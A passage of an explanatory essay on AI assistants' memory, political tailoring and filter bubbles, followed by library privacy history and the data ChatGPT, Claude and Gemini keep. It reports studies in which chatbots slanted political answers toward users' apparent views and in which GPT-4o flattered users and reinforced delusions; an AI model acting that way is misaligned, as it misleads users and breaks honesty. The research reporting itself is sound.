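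The third premise has held up better, because people rarely see anyone else's results. But the filter changes only one link in nine, usually to suit the user's location, so it matters little that users fail to notice it. Crooked Timber's *Bubble Trouble* (2011), an early review of the book, had already questioned whether the effects on individuals extend to politics. It conceded that democratic competition does not protect people from narrower horizons, but held that democracies are "far more robust against information bubbles than Pariser believes".

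### Why an assistant might be different

A search engine can tailor which links a person sees and in what order, but each link leads to the same page for everyone. An assistant can use the same sources for two users and still write one answer that focuses on steel jobs and another that focuses on furniture prices. A researcher who counted links, as Hannak's team did, would find no personalization. The assistant may also have much more information about each user, since people tell it about their jobs, worries and opinions in full sentences.

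Conversation may narrow what people look for even if the assistant treats everyone alike. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, asked 115 Americans to research a disputed policy, such as universal health care or forgiving student debt, and write a short essay about it. Some used ordinary web search and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents. The researchers then scored each person's queries:

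confirmatory querying = % of queries that favour the person's view − % that go against it

Someone who asks four questions, two favouring her view, one against it and one neutral, would score 50% − 25% = 25%. Participants averaged 1.5% with web search, 15% with the chatbot, and 16% with a version of the chatbot that linked to its sources. They typed keywords into the search engine but tended to write their opinions to the chatbot. One participant called American colleges overpriced and greedy before asking about debt forgiveness.

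The chatbot's users did not change their opinions more than the other participants, and their essays were no more one-sided. But when participants later read two new articles, the chatbot's users agreed more with the one on their own side, by about 1.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 points for people who had used web search. Twenty minutes of research with the chatbot may have made them less receptive to the other side.

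In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 more people a deliberately slanted chatbot. Confirmatory querying rose from 16% with the first experiment's neutral chatbots to 43% when the slant matched the user's opinion, but fell only to 12% when the slant opposed it. People whose chatbot agreed with them did not rate it as significantly more biased than others rated the neutral one, which supports Pariser's third premise.

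The experiment suggests a loop in which a leading question gets an agreeable answer, which prompts an even more leading question. It does not show that commercial assistants give agreeable answers, because the researchers introduced the slant themselves. The technology was also new in 2023, and people may have since learned to ask better questions.

### Invented partisans

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT would slant its answers without being told to. They invented two users who never named a party but held typically Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. They entered these views as custom instructions in one version and had ChatGPT save them to memory in another. They asked GPT-4o eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account with no profile.

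When the Republican with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes, innovation with less regulation, and secure borders. It told the matching Democrat to support universal education, action on climate change, and human rights. Some differences were omissions that a user could hardly notice. When asked whether voter registration should be necessary, for example, ChatGPT mentioned problems with the current system to the Democrat but not to the Republican. Its answers about the effects of climate change were similar for everyone.

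The researchers also measured how many words each pair of answers shared, using a score called Jaccard similarity:

J = number of different words in both answers / number of different words in either answer

A score of 1 means two answers use exactly the same words, and 0 means they share none. Answers to the Republican and the Democrat with memory profiles scored 0.24 on average. Answers to the two versions of the Republican scored 0.23, so answers to the same invented person were no more alike than answers to political opponents.

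Word overlap is a crude measure, since two answers can use the same words to argue opposite things. The larger problem is that the researchers asked most questions only once in each set-up. When they asked for news stories again on another day, the same accounts got mostly different stories. Chance seems unlikely to explain why an answer about improving the world mentioned border security, but the researchers cannot tell from this study how much of the overall difference came from politics.

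The profiles were also more explicit than those most ordinary users would leave. ChatGPT kept replying with counterarguments when it was sent messages opposing diversity programmes. After 20 messages it had saved nothing, so the researchers had to tell it directly to remember the opinion.

### The Princeton audit

The Princeton researchers avoided both problems in their audit of ChatGPT's memory by using real accounts and repeating every question. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, the Center for Information Technology Policy recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. The participants answered a survey about their party, ideology and voting plans, and the researchers did not share the answers with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent a set of political questions through their own accounts,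 twice with memory on and twice with it off.

Political scientists chose the questions, which covered four subjects:

- candidates' positions, such as where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption;
- the administration's record, including how the tariffs had affected the country;
- voting advice, such as whom someone in Texas should choose if she cared most about the cost of living;
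- local election news.

Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). The researchers did not tell them which answers had used memory.

In simplified form, the effect of memory beyond chance variation is:

extra difference = average |on − off| − average |off₁ − off₂|

Here "on" and "off" are the ratings of answers with and without memory, and off₁ and off₂ are the ratings of two answers without it. If two answers without memory typically differ by 0.8 points, and an answer with memory differs from one without by 0.9, then memory accounts for 0.1 points of that difference and chance for the other 0.8.

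The actual extra difference, counting movement in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers also found an average shift toward the user's own party of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points by the same conversion. If Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved equally, memory would put them about 0.16 points further apart on a scale that spans six points. The first result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The shift toward the user's party, which is the result that bears on filter bubbles, is less certain (p < 0.05).

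An average shift of 0.08 points could mean that every answer moved by an amount no reader would notice, or that eight answers in a hundred moved by a full point while the others stayed the same. The second case would matter much more to the people who got those eight answers.

In the Princeton audit, judges found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates. The two findings are compatible because the audit covered only ChatGPT and a fixed set of questions, and chatbots answer hundreds of millions of people.

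The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT tailors political answers. It is weaker evidence that tailoring narrows the range of arguments users see, because the researchers rated slant instead of breadth, and an answer can lean slightly toward one party and still cover every important argument. The audit fits Pariser's premise that people do not notice the tailoring, since a user with memory on never sees the answer she would have got with it off. It does not test his fourth premise, because the researchers measured answers and not what people believed after reading them.

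The shift is also much smaller than Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's examples suggest. Real accounts contain recipes, homework and emails along with the occasional political opinion, so ChatGPT often has little information about the user's politics.

The analysis is preliminary, and its emphasis has changed. On 9 November, the Center for Information Technology Policy reported in a first version that answers given with memory on cited government websites slightly less often and were 3% shorter, while the 18 November summary reports no substantial difference in sources. The sample was small and limited to people willing to install the extension. The comparison may also miss some of the tailoring, because ChatGPT can often access a user's name and rough location even with memory off.

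### What AI judges can miss

AI judges let the researchers rate thousands of answers within days, and using models from two companies reduced the risk that one model's quirks would decide the result. A consistent political bias in a judge would also do little harm. If a judge rated every answer half a point too close to the Republican side, the error would cancel out when the researchers compared answers with memory on and off.

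Omissions that the judges miss are a bigger problem. If ChatGPT leaves out the effect of tariffs on farm exports when it answers a Republican in Iowa, a judge that also overlooks this effect will rate the answer as balanced, and the measured effect of memory will be too small. The judges, one of which came from OpenAI, may also share ChatGPT's blind spots. OpenAI's own bias test has the same weakness. Judges could also recognise some of the answers that used memory. If an answer began by mentioning the user's work as a nurse, for example, a judge could guess her politics from her job.

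A single scale from Democratic to Republican also misses some kinds of tailoring. If ChatGPT gave one user only economic arguments about immigration and another only moral ones, both answers might score zero.

Human raters would help but would not settle every question. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants rated how chatbots responded to users with delusions or conspiracy theories. Their ratings correlated at only 0.41 across individual behaviours and 0.52 for the overall scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Each agreed more closely with an AI judge than with the other. For political answers, it would be especially useful to ask Democrats and Republicans to rate the same pairs, as Stray and colleagues did for default answers.

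### Testing the product people use

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model. This is cheap and fast, but it leaves out much of what surrounds the model in a product such as ChatGPT, including the company's system prompt, its safety filters and the stored memory of the user. Researchers can use an API test with an empty history to measure an assistant's default slant, but not to find out what it tells a particular person.

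Kirgis and colleagues found that a model can behave differently through the API and on the website even without memory. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with two ChatGPT models, half through the API and half through the website, with another AI playing a troubled user. GPT-4o flattered users, reinforced delusions and otherwise behaved badly almost twice as much through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the website. For GPT-5, the difference in bad behavior was smaller and in the opposite direction. A researcher who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how badly GPT-4o behaved on the website and slightly underestimated how badly GPT-5 did.

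Results can also become outdated quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, under the same model name, it showed far more good behaviour than bad. They used temporary chats on the website, so their study did not test the effects of memory, but it gives a good reason to distrust claims about filter bubbles that rest on API tests alone. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) states the same conclusion for benchmarks.

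Testing the real product is slow, however. The experiments in that paper were limited to 150 queries every three hours, and the paper warns that companies' terms of service may forbid automated browsing even for research. The Princeton team avoided some of these difficulties by asking users to lend their accounts, which is also the only way to test memories that people have built up themselves.

### One answer for everyone

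A company could prevent political tailoring by having its assistant ignore what it remembers about a user whenever they ask about politics. Its users would then all get much the same answer, which carries the opposite risk of making their opinions more alike. Any slant in the answer would reach all of them, and if it left out a good argument about tariffs, over a hundred million people might never hear it.

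A uniform slant can also affect an election more than a tailored one of the same strength. Suppose a million voters use an assistant and split evenly between two candidates. If the assistant moves 1% of all the voters from the first candidate to the second, the second wins by 510,000 to 490,000. If it instead strengthens each voter's existing preference, the result stays at 500,000 each, although the two groups may trust each other less.

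Some experiments suggest that this risk is real. Sharma and colleagues describe a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of an issue. Both their texts and their later opinions leaned toward that side. In the 2024 experiment, several models increased support for Joe Biden among people of different politics.

Different assistants can also come to rely on the same sources. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes *Washington Post* tests in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a largely AI-made voter guide, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot did so in 75%. Claude began linking to it often in the second round of tests. One man controls the site, so his mistakes or preferences could reach users of all three assistants, whatever their politics.

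Competition between assistants may, however, preserve some variety, at least among people who use different ones. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, read and cited about the 2026 Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the *New York Times* while Claude relied on Wikipedia. But different sources can still lead to the same conclusion, and most people are unlikely to ask two assistants the same question.

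Giving everyone the same answer also need not give them the same opinions. Schools across a country can all own the same encyclopedia without their pupils agreeing about politics, and an answer that sets out the best cases for and against tariffs gives readers arguments for either side. The risk of uniform opinion is greatest when the shared answer reaches a verdict or always offers the same three arguments. Even a balanced answer could gradually make those arguments the only ones people know.

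The two risks can occur together. In Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's study, the answers given to the account without a profile shared more words with the Democrat's (0.31 and 0.32) than with the Republican's (0.25 and 0.26). If that pattern is not due to chance, ChatGPT's default answers already resembled those it gave a Democrat, and turning off personalization would mainly have changed the Republican's answers.

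### Which risk is larger

Existing studies cannot settle whether tailored answers create filter bubbles. The Princeton researchers compared ChatGPT with memory on to ChatGPT with memory off, so their result leaves out any slant present in both. Stray and colleagues measured the default slant as a gap in human approval, which nobody can convert to the Princeton scale. Neither team followed people over time.

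A better experiment would randomly assign people to three groups for at least six months. One group would use an assistant with memory, another would use the same assistant without memory, and the third would get only a list of links. Researchers would survey everyone's opinions before and after, and ask them to state the best arguments on each side. The two risks would produce different results.

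| Risk | Memory compared with no memory | No memory compared with links only |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | Opposing groups move further apart and know fewer of each other's arguments | Little difference |
| Uniform opinion | Little difference | Opinions move the same way or cluster together, and people repeat the same few arguments |

Such an experiment would have to be large. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in people's opinions. The effect on opinions is probably smaller than the effect on the answers, and detecting a shift of 0.05 standard deviations would require four times as many people. The Facebook experiments had samples in the tens of thousands, which the researchers could recruit because Meta cooperated.

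Monitoring the answers would be cheaper. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends asking many models the same political questions daily or weekly and recording the answers, which could reveal undisclosed changes and show whether different companies' answers are becoming more alike. Researchers could also ask the questions from volunteers' accounts to track how much answers differ between users of the same product.

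European law may help researchers get data. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' product recommendations, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. That status brings independent audits and gives researchers access to data. Records of how answers to one political question vary across many thousands of accounts would be more informative than another test with three invented users, provided OpenAI could supply the records without revealing who had asked.

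## What an assistant may know and remember about its user

Records of political answers from thousands of ChatGPT accounts would also reveal what people had asked about their health, debts and marriages. Assistants need some personal information to personalize answers. Librarians have generally tried to keep as little of it as possible, because they think people read less freely when someone may be watching.

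### The argument for intellectual privacy

In *The Dangers of Surveillance*, the American law professor Richards (2013) argues for what he calls intellectual privacy, which is protection from surveillance or interference while people think, read and talk with those they trust. He bases the argument on two claims. The first is a value judgement that free citizens should be able to make up their own minds about ideas. The second is an empirical claim that people who know they are being watched avoid ideas that others might find deviant. If both are true, a society that values independent opinions should protect records of what people read. For example, a library patron who wants to read an author her neighbours despise, perhaps only to learn why they despise him, may not borrow the book if she expects them to find out.

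Richards supports the empirical claim with fiction such as *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and with social research, including studies of communist states. He also appeals to American free speech law, in which courts distrust rules that might deter people from speaking, even without exact proof of how much speech was lost. He wants courts to protect reading in the same way. This legal argument offers a reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it does not make the empirical claim more likely to be true.

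The judge Richard Posner, whom Richards quotes, objected that a computer cannot invade anyone's privacy by sifting data because it is not a sentient being. This argument seems to apply to AI assistants, since company staff never read most conversations. But Richards points out that governments can buy or subpoena companies' records, and that companies can use data to influence people. The retailer Target, for example, used purchases such as unscented lotion to work out which customers were pregnant, without needing an employee to read anyone's shopping list. It wanted to win their business while their shopping habits were changing.

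*Addressing the Harm of Total Surveillance*, a reply to Richards, argues that intellectual privacy is too narrow a basis for policy and favors limiting technologies capable of broad, indiscriminate surveillance. This criticism has some force for assistants, because people also tell them about symptoms, money and family quarrels, while a library loan record mostly shows titles.

### Wikipedia traffic after the 2013 disclosures

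*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tested the empirical claim by counting monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda. In June 2013, partway through that period, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency was collecting internet users' data on a large scale.

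Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19%. To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, Penney fitted this model:

views in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × after + *d* × months after + error

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. The trend before the disclosures is *b*, the immediate change is *c*, and the change in the trend is *d*. Penney left out the article on Hamas because fighting in Gaza had twice caused a sharp rise in its traffic. Before the disclosures, monthly views of the other 47 articles were rising by about 41,000 each month. They then fell immediately by 694,000, or just under 25%, and continued to fall by about 26,000 a month.

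Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in the same month, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points unexplained. Penney also compared the 30 articles that survey respondents had rated most sensitive with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26%, and views of the security articles fell by 19%, excluding two with extreme traffic. He calls the 19% drop statistically insignificant, but its p-value in his appendix is 0.010. When he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months, the security articles' drop was no longer significant, while the sensitive articles still showed a drop of 25%.

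Penney had no true control group and could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, so part of the drop could be a return to normal. An earlier study by Marthews and Tucker found a smaller fall of about 5% in Google searches for sensitive terms. The two studies are reasonable evidence that surveillance deters some reading, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

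They also measured reactions to news about a government agency, and people may worry less about a company that stores their recipes. The NSA had been collecting data for years before the disclosures, so readers seem to have reacted to learning about the collection. An assistant's users may likewise ask freely until they discover how much it has stored.

### How librarians came to protect reading records

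The American Library Association (ALA) had included confidentiality in its code of ethics since 1939, but librarians still had to work out what that required when investigators asked for records. In 1970, US Treasury agents asked public libraries who had borrowed books on explosives. The ALA responded in 1971 with a policy that libraries should keep loan records confidential unless they received a court order or similar legal demand. Its current code covers "information sought or received" as well as borrowing, so it also protects questions asked at the reference desk.

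In the 1970s and 1980s, the FBI ran what it called the Library Awareness Program. Agents visited technical and university libraries, mainly around New York, and asked staff to report on readers from the Soviet Union and its allies. The program became widely known in 1987, after librarians at Columbia University refused to cooperate. The FBI later searched its files for information on 266 people connected with the affair, to see whether the Soviet Union was behind the criticism.

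Meanwhile, states were turning the ethical rule into law. Forty-eight states and the District of Columbia now have statutes on the confidentiality of library records, and in Hawaii and Kentucky, attorney general opinions offer similar protection. The statutes generally allow disclosure under a court order, but they differ on details such as whether parents may see their children's records.

In 2005, the FBI served Library Connection, a group of Connecticut libraries, with a national security letter, which the FBI can issue without a judge's approval. The FBI wanted to know who had used a library computer during 45 minutes one afternoon several months earlier. The letter came with a gag order, so the four librarians who challenged it had to sue as "John Doe" and could not tell Congress about their case while it debated renewing the law behind the letter. A federal judge ruled against the gag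 order that September. The government stopped defending it in April 2006, a few weeks after Congress had renewed the law, and later withdrew its demand for the records.

A confidentiality law stops a librarian from volunteering a patron's record but does not let her withhold it from a court. This is one reason many libraries delete the link between a patron and a book once the patron returns it. The library can still count how often people borrow the book, but it has no list of borrowers to hand over.

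### The dispute over borrowing histories

A library that deletes its records of who borrowed what loses information it could use to recommend books. Some librarians think patrons lose too much this way, since people forget which novels in a series they have read, or never hear of an obscure book they would enjoy. In 2005, the University of Huddersfield in England began using past loans to show students what else the borrowers of a book had taken out. A library can do this while keeping very little personal information. Once it knows that 40 patrons borrowed both Lighthizer and Irwin, it can delete their names and keep the number. But it has to link each patron's loans long enough to make the count, and a count of one or two could identify someone in a small town.

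Other librarians object to keeping any such history because police, hackers or a future manager could misuse it. Some were especially critical in 2011, when Amazon began lending Kindle books through American libraries and kept its own records of the loans. Many catalogues now compromise by keeping a reading history only if the patron turns it on. *The Perils of Social Reading* (Richards, 2012) similarly argued that people should share their reading by conscious choice, in response to apps that posted it to Facebook.

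### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. It can use these details to word its web searches as well as its answers. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave things out. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries. ChatGPT had created most of them without the user asking, and they often contained psychological or other personal information.

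Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It stores information, including facts about users' work and the people in their lives, as separate topics that users can read, edit or delete. By default it does not store information about politics, religion, health or similar subjects. Users can choose to include these subjects, but Claude never saves some details, such as immigration status or criminal history. Under the default settings, Claude might remember that a user's husband works at a steel mill but not that she supports tariffs.

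This exclusion is useful, but Claude could still guess a user's politics from her job, town and hobbies. The setting also mainly limits the profile, because the original conversations stay in her history unless she deletes them.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers the user's prompts and files, summaries of chats, "personalised insights", and information from connected services, which can include Search and YouTube history. With the right permissions, Gemini's mobile apps can also collect contacts, call logs and screen content. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off.

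All three companies also offer temporary sessions.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |
| How long the company keeps a copy | Up to 30 days | 30 days by default | 72 hours |
| Does it train models on the chat? | Not unless the user saves it | No | No |

A temporary session can still be personalized. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users can choose whether the chat draws on existing memories, but only before they send the first message. InternetUA's *ChatGPT вас не забув* (2026) reports that personalization is off by default.

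After a user turns memory off for the whole account, some information also remains, often including her name and approximate location. ChatGPT keeps past chats in the user's history, and OpenAI may still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Gemini estimates the user's general area from her device, her internet address, or the home and work addresses in her Google account.

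Deleting one fact can take several steps. If the steelworker's wife wants ChatGPT to forget her husband's job, she must delete the saved memory and the chat where she mentioned it, then check the summary, her files and any connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories it produced. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity. Google disconnects chats from her account before sending them to outside reviewers.

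### Training, advertising and courts

In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of six American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concluded that all six appeared to train models on users' chats by default, and that some kept the chats indefinitely. According to Schuager (2026), in *Los 3 ajustes clave que debes desactivar en ChatGPT*, this is still the default for personal ChatGPT accounts, and the setting can cover remembered information as well as chats. Google does not train its models on new chats if the user turns off the setting that saves her activity, unless she sends feedback, which also allows Google to collect her chats from the previous 24 hours.

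OpenAI has begun showing advertisements to users of its Free and Go plans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reports that OpenAI chooses them based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. However, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, OpenAI's privacy policy for the European Union says that generic advertisements depend on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, while personalized ones also use earlier chats if the user consents. Teixeira (2026), in *ChatGPT começa a exibir anúncios e usa histórico para personalização*, reports that OpenAI says it does not share personal data with advertisers. An advertiser could still learn from a click what a user was discussing, for instance if a moving company's advertisement appeared only in conversations about relocating. Google does not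 use Gemini chats to show advertisements and promises to tell users if this changes.

Courts can obtain users' conversations even if the company did not intend to keep or share them. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. That duty ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations with users' names removed. The users were not parties to the case, and conversations without names can still contain other identifying details that people typed.

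Investigators can also ask about one person. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported that federal agents had used a warrant to find out who had typed particular prompts into ChatGPT. The request resembled the one in Connecticut, except that a judge had approved it, which is the minimum Richards asks for. Most library confidentiality statutes apply only to libraries, so they would rarely help a ChatGPT user.

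### The ALA's 2026 guidance on AI

The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) asks libraries to promote an opt-in model, in which people clearly consent before they use an AI service. It also recommends that staff enter no borrowing histories, reference questions or other identifying information into an AI system unless the library has formally approved the system for that purpose. Approval should include a privacy and security review and limits on how long the vendor keeps data and on its use for training. If a library cannot find out what happens to the data, it should delay, limit or refuse use of the system.

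Two recommendations deal directly with personalization. Libraries should review tools that rank or recommend material when they introduce them, after major changes and on a regular schedule, to see whether particular viewpoints, authors or languages have become harder to find. They should also keep a way of finding material in the collection that works the same for everyone, such as browsing by subject or searching for a known title. A patron can then compare what the software recommends to her with what anyone else would find.

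The guidance gives libraries considerable discretion. It says users should be able to opt out "when possible", and if a vendor does not allow a full audit, the library may record this and examine whatever evidence it has. A small branch that depends on one catalogue company may have little choice. The guidance covers only tools that libraries provide, not a patron's own ChatGPT account.

AI companies could adopt both ideas. An assistant could let users press a button beside each personalized political answer to see how it would answer without memory. This would cost little if the assistant generated the second answer only on request. For audits, a company could test the assistant with invented accounts that have different histories, which would not expose anyone's records, and then check the results with volunteers.

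### Tailoring answers with less data

In the simplest design, users include any relevant background with each question, as library patrons do in a reference interview. Someone who writes "I live in a steel town; how have the tariffs affected places like mine?" gets a relevant answer without a stored profile. She must repeat herself next time. The company also still receives what she wrote, so this design protects her privacy only if the company soon deletes its logs.

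An editable profile saves a user from repeating herself and lets her correct mistakes. It works best when complete, because she cannot remove a fact she cannot see. But seeing the profile could also make her more cautious. If readers avoided Wikipedia articles after learning about surveillance, a user who finds "worried about her marriage" in her profile may stop asking about it. Showing people what an assistant remembers is therefore only a partial substitute for remembering less.

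A third design keeps the profile on the user's device. Suppose the profile contains 40 facts and the device sends only the two relevant to each question. The company sees much less at any one time, but if it keeps every request under the same account, 20 questions could reveal all 40 facts. To prevent this, the company would have to delete requests quickly or receive them in a form that it cannot link together. Running the whole model on the device would also avoid the problem, though models small enough for a phone are usually less capable. People who share or lose a device would also need some protection.

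Sessions without memory suit questions that a user would hesitate to ask under her own name. But she has to recognise in advance that a question is sensitive, and a conversation about sleep can become one about depression after several messages. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude lets users change a chat's memory setting after the first message. It would help if users could make a chat temporary later and delete anything the assistant had already saved from it.

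These designs work better together. A company could keep a short, visible profile of practical facts, ask for political or medical details only when a question needs them, and delete the logs within days. Users would lose some convenience, and the company would lose some training data.

### People who want to be remembered

Many people would reject that trade. A man with a chronic illness may not want to list his medicines every time he asks about a new symptom, and a student with dyslexia may want every explanation in the same format. Anthropic offers its opt-in for sensitive subjects to people who would rather not keep explaining them. If adults may choose to keep a reading history at the library, it seems paternalistic to forbid them to use an assistant's memory, which is much more useful.

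This is a strong argument for offering memory, but a weaker one for turning it on by default. Two-thirds of the ChatGPT users in the study by Wang and colleagues did not know that ChatGPT kept an editable memory, and people cannot choose a feature they have not heard of. They also need to know roughly where their information may go. Anthropic now shares one memory between Claude's chats and Cowork, its tool for longer tasks, so a detail from a personal chat could influence a work document. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* reports that Claude chats that users had shared unexpectedly appeared in Google Search in July.

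Refusing should also be affordable. Richards describes the legal scholar Scott Peppet's prediction that privacy will "unravel" as companies reward people for giving it up, as when an insurer offers cheaper cover to drivers who let it monitor them. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's European policy mentions a free version of ChatGPT that has no advertisements but has unspecified "additional restrictions". If those restrictions make the product much worse, poorer users will be less free to refuse than subscribers.

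Even well-informed consent covers only the person who gives it. A steelworker's wife can agree to let an assistant remember her own job, but her husband has not agreed to let a company store his, and he may not know that she mentioned it. Assistants could use facts about other people during a conversation but ask before saving them.
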